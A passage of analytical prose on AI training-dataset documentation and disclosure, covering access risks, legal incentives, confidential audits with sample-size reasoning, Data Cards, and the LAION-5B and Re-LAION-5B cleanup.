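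Publishing a dataset can make harmful material easier to access even if it was already on the public web, because the dataset gathers scattered material in one place and keeps text after the original page has gone. Publishers can limit this access by matching images against hash lists before release, restricting the dataset to vetted researchers, or offering a search tool that returns counts without the text. They can also correct a dataset without handing out a list of the worst entries, as LAION did with Re-LAION-5B.

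Disclosure also invites lawsuits. Gebru and colleagues concede that a datasheet may expose a company to legal risk or reveal proprietary information. A photographer who finds a picture in a public dataset can sue a developer that used the dataset, while a competitor that trained on the same picture in secret has less to fear. Photographers therefore have reason to want disclosure, but the legal risk explains why companies rarely disclose voluntarily. It is also a good reason for rules that bind every developer. Such rules remove the disadvantage of being the only one to disclose, though each company still has an incentive to answer as vaguely as the law allows.

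A confidential audit would avoid much of this conflict. An outside body could search the data on the company's own computers and publish only the results. Finding nothing harmful in n random items, however, shows only that the harmful share is below about 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence. To show that the share is below two per million, roughly the confirmed rate of CSAM in Amazon's data, the auditor would have to check 1.5 million items. That is too many for people to review, so the audit would depend on classifiers and hash lists, which also make errors.

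### Whether documentation changes outputs

No direct evidence shows that documenting a dataset makes a model less likely to produce harmful material. Pushkarna and colleagues report that writing Data Cards led some teams to reconsider how they had designed their datasets. In one case, reviewers questioned why nearly 40% of the age labels in a set of pictures were "unknown". These are a company's observations of its own teams, and they concern label quality rather than abuse or model output.

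Developers used LAION-5B despite its makers' published warning about harmful images, and links to illegal images stayed in it until outsiders audited the dataset. The auditors needed the data itself, because a written description wouldn't have shown them which links to remove. Public access therefore has a better record than documentation at getting harmful material removed.

Researchers could measure how much a cleaner dataset leads to cleaner outputs by using the two versions of Re-LAION-5B, one of which LAION filtered more strictly. They could train the same image generator on each version and compare the images produced from an empty prompt. The difference would be the effect of the stricter filter. Documentation would have contributed only if it led developers to choose the stricter version.
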